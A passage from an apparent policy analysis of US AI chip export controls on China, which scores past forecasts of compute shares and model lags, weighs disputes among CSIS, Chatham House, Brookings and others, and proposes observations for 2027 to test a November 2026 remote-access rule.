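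Numerical forecasts are easier to score. Two of the forecasts below come from the AI Futures Project. The others come from Lutnick, whom Miller cited; the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*; and TrendForce, as quoted in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

| Forecast | Source | Best evidence by late 2026 |
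|---|---|---|
| The US keeps about 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15% through 2027 | AI Futures Project | US 72%; China 9%, or 14% with rented chips |
| Chinese models trail by three to six months | AI Futures Project | About six months in early 2026 |
| Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Lutnick | About 805,000 |
| Huawei produces about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | CFR | Slightly under 4% |
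| Chinese designs take 50% of the AI chip market in 2026 | TrendForce | Nearly 90% of the high-end market |

The Huawei forecasts show that a ratio can be roughly right even when the count behind it is wrong. CFR used what it called very aggressive assumptions of 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted almost exactly 800,000 for 2025, four times Lutnick's figure, while Epoch AI expects only 1.5 million for 2026. Huawei's share of computing power stayed tiny under both the high and low figures because Nvidia makes so much more. TrendForce's early forecast was too low mainly because the US and Chinese governments kept Nvidia out of the market.

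### When Chinese models will match Mythos Preview

In July 2026, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach a score of 161 on the ECI, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by March 7, 2027. The forecast is still open, and its 90 percent range runs from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027.

The range is too narrow because it treats Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 as exact. The model has no official ECI score, and its true score could be anywhere from 158 to 166. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, so a target of 158 would make its date about two and a half months earlier, and a target of 166 would make it more than four months later. Anthropic's Fable 5 would be a better target because it has an official ECI score, which is 160.

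scaling01 also projected individual companies and got earlier dates, December 23 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai. China reaches the score as soon as one company does, so these forecasts conflict with the March date. scaling01 warns that the trends for single companies are steep but uncertain. A result in January would fit all three ranges, so it wouldn't tell us which method was better.

The forecast is a rough guide to what Chinese developers would have done if nothing had changed, because scaling01 made it four months before the remote-access rule. However, it is not directly about the controls.

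### Disagreements about facts

Critics of the controls generally accept that Chinese developers have less compute because of them, and the factual disputes are about what followed. Chatham House says the evidence suggests the controls reduced Chinese developers' compute, and CSIS agrees that they limited China's access to the best chips in the short term.

One question is whether the chip shortage made models worse. Miller concluded that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in model quality, though they had slowed Chinese chipmaking and perhaps made it harder to deploy AI widely. Miller considered how chipmaking would have developed without the restrictions but did not do the same for models, relying instead on the small gap in benchmark scores.

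Chatham House thinks policy has relied too much on hardware, because developers can get more from each chip, smugglers and resellers can supply some of the chips they lack, and countries benefit from AI by using it widely, often in the form of small models that need few advanced chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* accepts that Chinese companies build competitive models with less compute but judges the damage by how many customers they can serve. After releasing GLM-4.7, Z.ai limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. This is good evidence of a shortage at one company, although a sudden jump in demand can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips.

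The other factual dispute is whether the controls helped build a rival chip industry, and CSIS makes a reasonable case that they did. Despite state support since 2014, Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, but their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. CSIS argues that the fear of being cut off persuaded Chinese buyers to choose domestic suppliers, which decades of official pressure had failed to do. CSIS also cites a 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but this is much weaker evidence because the October rules covered less than three months of that year.

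Asia Society replies that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards inferior products at a critical time. It cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced chips cost 40 to 50 percent more to make than TSMC's equivalents, with about a third of the yield. Both accounts can be true, because Chinese suppliers can gain customers while the country as a whole has fewer good chips, which is what the counts show so far. CSIS's warning is about the longer term, and nobody can test it yet.

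Some opponents of tighter controls predict that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Beijing's decisions to tell companies not to buy the H20 in 2025 and to block the H200 in 2026 count against this, since Chinese developers wanted more compute. Renting American chips seems to have made China more dependent than buying them did, at least until November.

### How much a lead of some months is worth

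People can agree on all the measurements so far and still disagree about the controls. Rhodium traces much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that the first developer to reach that point could gain a decisive lead. If so, being six months ahead might matter enormously. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and other opponents see self-improvement as one more step in normal development. In their view, a rival six months behind would get most of the same benefits a little later.

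CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, as supporters of the controls do, that the real contest is over advanced AI, and that analysts pay too much attention to semiconductors. This is a case for judging the controls by their effect on AI, but CSIS has also published a warning about their effect on the chip industry.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that blocking exports of the best chips makes sense if AI that far exceeds human ability is close and only those chips can produce it. If such AI isn't close, the paper says, the controls cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market and give that market to Chinese competitors, in return for a temporary lead in a product that many companies can supply.

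Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on the ECI in November 2025, and Mythos Preview reached an estimated 161 less than five months later. AI progress had therefore not levelled off in February 2026, when Brookings thought it had. This undermines Brookings' reason for relaxing the controls at that time, but not its point that the value of a lead depends on what the leader can do with it.

Supporters of tight controls also make an argument that doesn't depend on winning a race. As Rhodium describes it, the United States may want to slow its own most advanced development for safety reasons, but can do so only if China slows down as well. On this argument, the lead is valuable because it gives American developers time to be careful. Whether they would use the time that way depends on American politics and companies, so it can't be determined by measuring Chinese models.

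Rhodium accuses everyone involved of playing down the drawbacks of their preferred policy. The main advocates also have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

### What carries over to other rules and countries

The evidence from China applies best to goods with very few suppliers. One company designs most of the world's AI chips, so American rules could reduce supply quickly. But Japanese and European exporters of chipmaking equipment increased their sales to China after the American controls. An American rule on a product with many makers would need allies to adopt it too, and Chatham House complains that Washington changes its policy too often for allies to plan around it.

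China is also an unusual target. It has its own chipmakers, large technology companies and developers who can quickly copy published methods. A country without a chip industry would find it harder to replace lost imports. But few such countries have a frontier developer to slow down, so controls would mainly affect how much AI they could use.

Chatham House would add limits on who can use advanced models, what they can ask and how much they can ask. The record of the chip controls is weak evidence about how such rules would perform, because the rules would work by preventing distillation and misuse instead of reducing the supply of compute. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of limits on the leading developers. Chinese companies made up for part of their shortage by learning from American models and research. A leader that lost the same share of its compute would have nobody ahead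 to learn from, so it would probably lose more time.

### The November 2026 rule as a new test

Unlike a ban on sales, the remote-access rule can take away compute that developers already use, once the grace period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027. Companies also had little time to prepare. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12, they were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. The rule took effect a week later.

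Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. They also note a remaining gap, since Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

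The effect on China's overall lag may still be too small to detect. Rented chips are about 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Losing all of them permanently would add about two months to the lag at the illustrative rates, which is within the margin of error of the benchmark comparisons. For a developer that lost 70 percent of its compute, the same formula gives six months, about the delay that Moonshot fears for Kimi K4. This larger effect is another reason to compare Chinese developers with each other.

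Researchers also need to start measuring at the right date. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the week the rule came out (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*), so that model can't show any effect. Because the deadline is in February and a training run takes about three months, the first models to show the full effect should appear around the middle of 2027.

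The table gives results that would support each view. The dates for the ECI score come from scaling01's forecast.

| Observation in 2027 | The controls slow developers | The controls matter little | The controls backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute available to Chinese developers | Falls or stops growing | Licences, smuggling or new sites replace the rented chips | Chinese chips replace most of the rented ones |
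| First Chinese model to reach 161 on the ECI | After June 18 | By about March 7 | By about March 7, with later gains coming from models trained on Chinese chips |
| Developers that relied most on renting | Fall several months behind other Chinese developers | Keep pace | Keep pace after switching to Chinese chips |
| Service to customers | More limits on use, higher prices | No unusual limits | Limits at first, then rapid growth |

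Neither a first score of 161 between March and June nor a single late model would support any of these views. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* notes that American AI companies are cracking down on distillation while the government restricts chips. Companies that rent a lot of computing power but distil little will be the most useful cases for separating the two effects.

Brookings wrote in February 2026 that Z.ai had built GLM-5 entirely with Chinese chips. If the company still works that way, losing access to rented Nvidia chips should hardly affect it. Yet unnamed people told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5. If it does, Z.ai relied more on American hardware than Brookings believed.

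The rule may also change. Morrison Foerster notes that the public can comment until January 19, 2027, and that the same rule makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced processors made abroad. This restriction could reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips just as developers need them to replace rented ones. If so, slow growth in Chinese chips in 2027 would be weak evidence against the backfire argument, which mostly concerns later years. Testing CSIS's prediction requires data from around 2030, when Rhodium's weak and strong production scenarios would differ widely.

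Resolving the dispute over the value of a lead requires different evidence. The case that a few months could be decisive would be stronger if AI took over more of the research and the best American ECI score rose much faster than 14 points a year. Slower progress, with Chinese models providing similar benefits half a year later, would instead support Brookings's opposing view.
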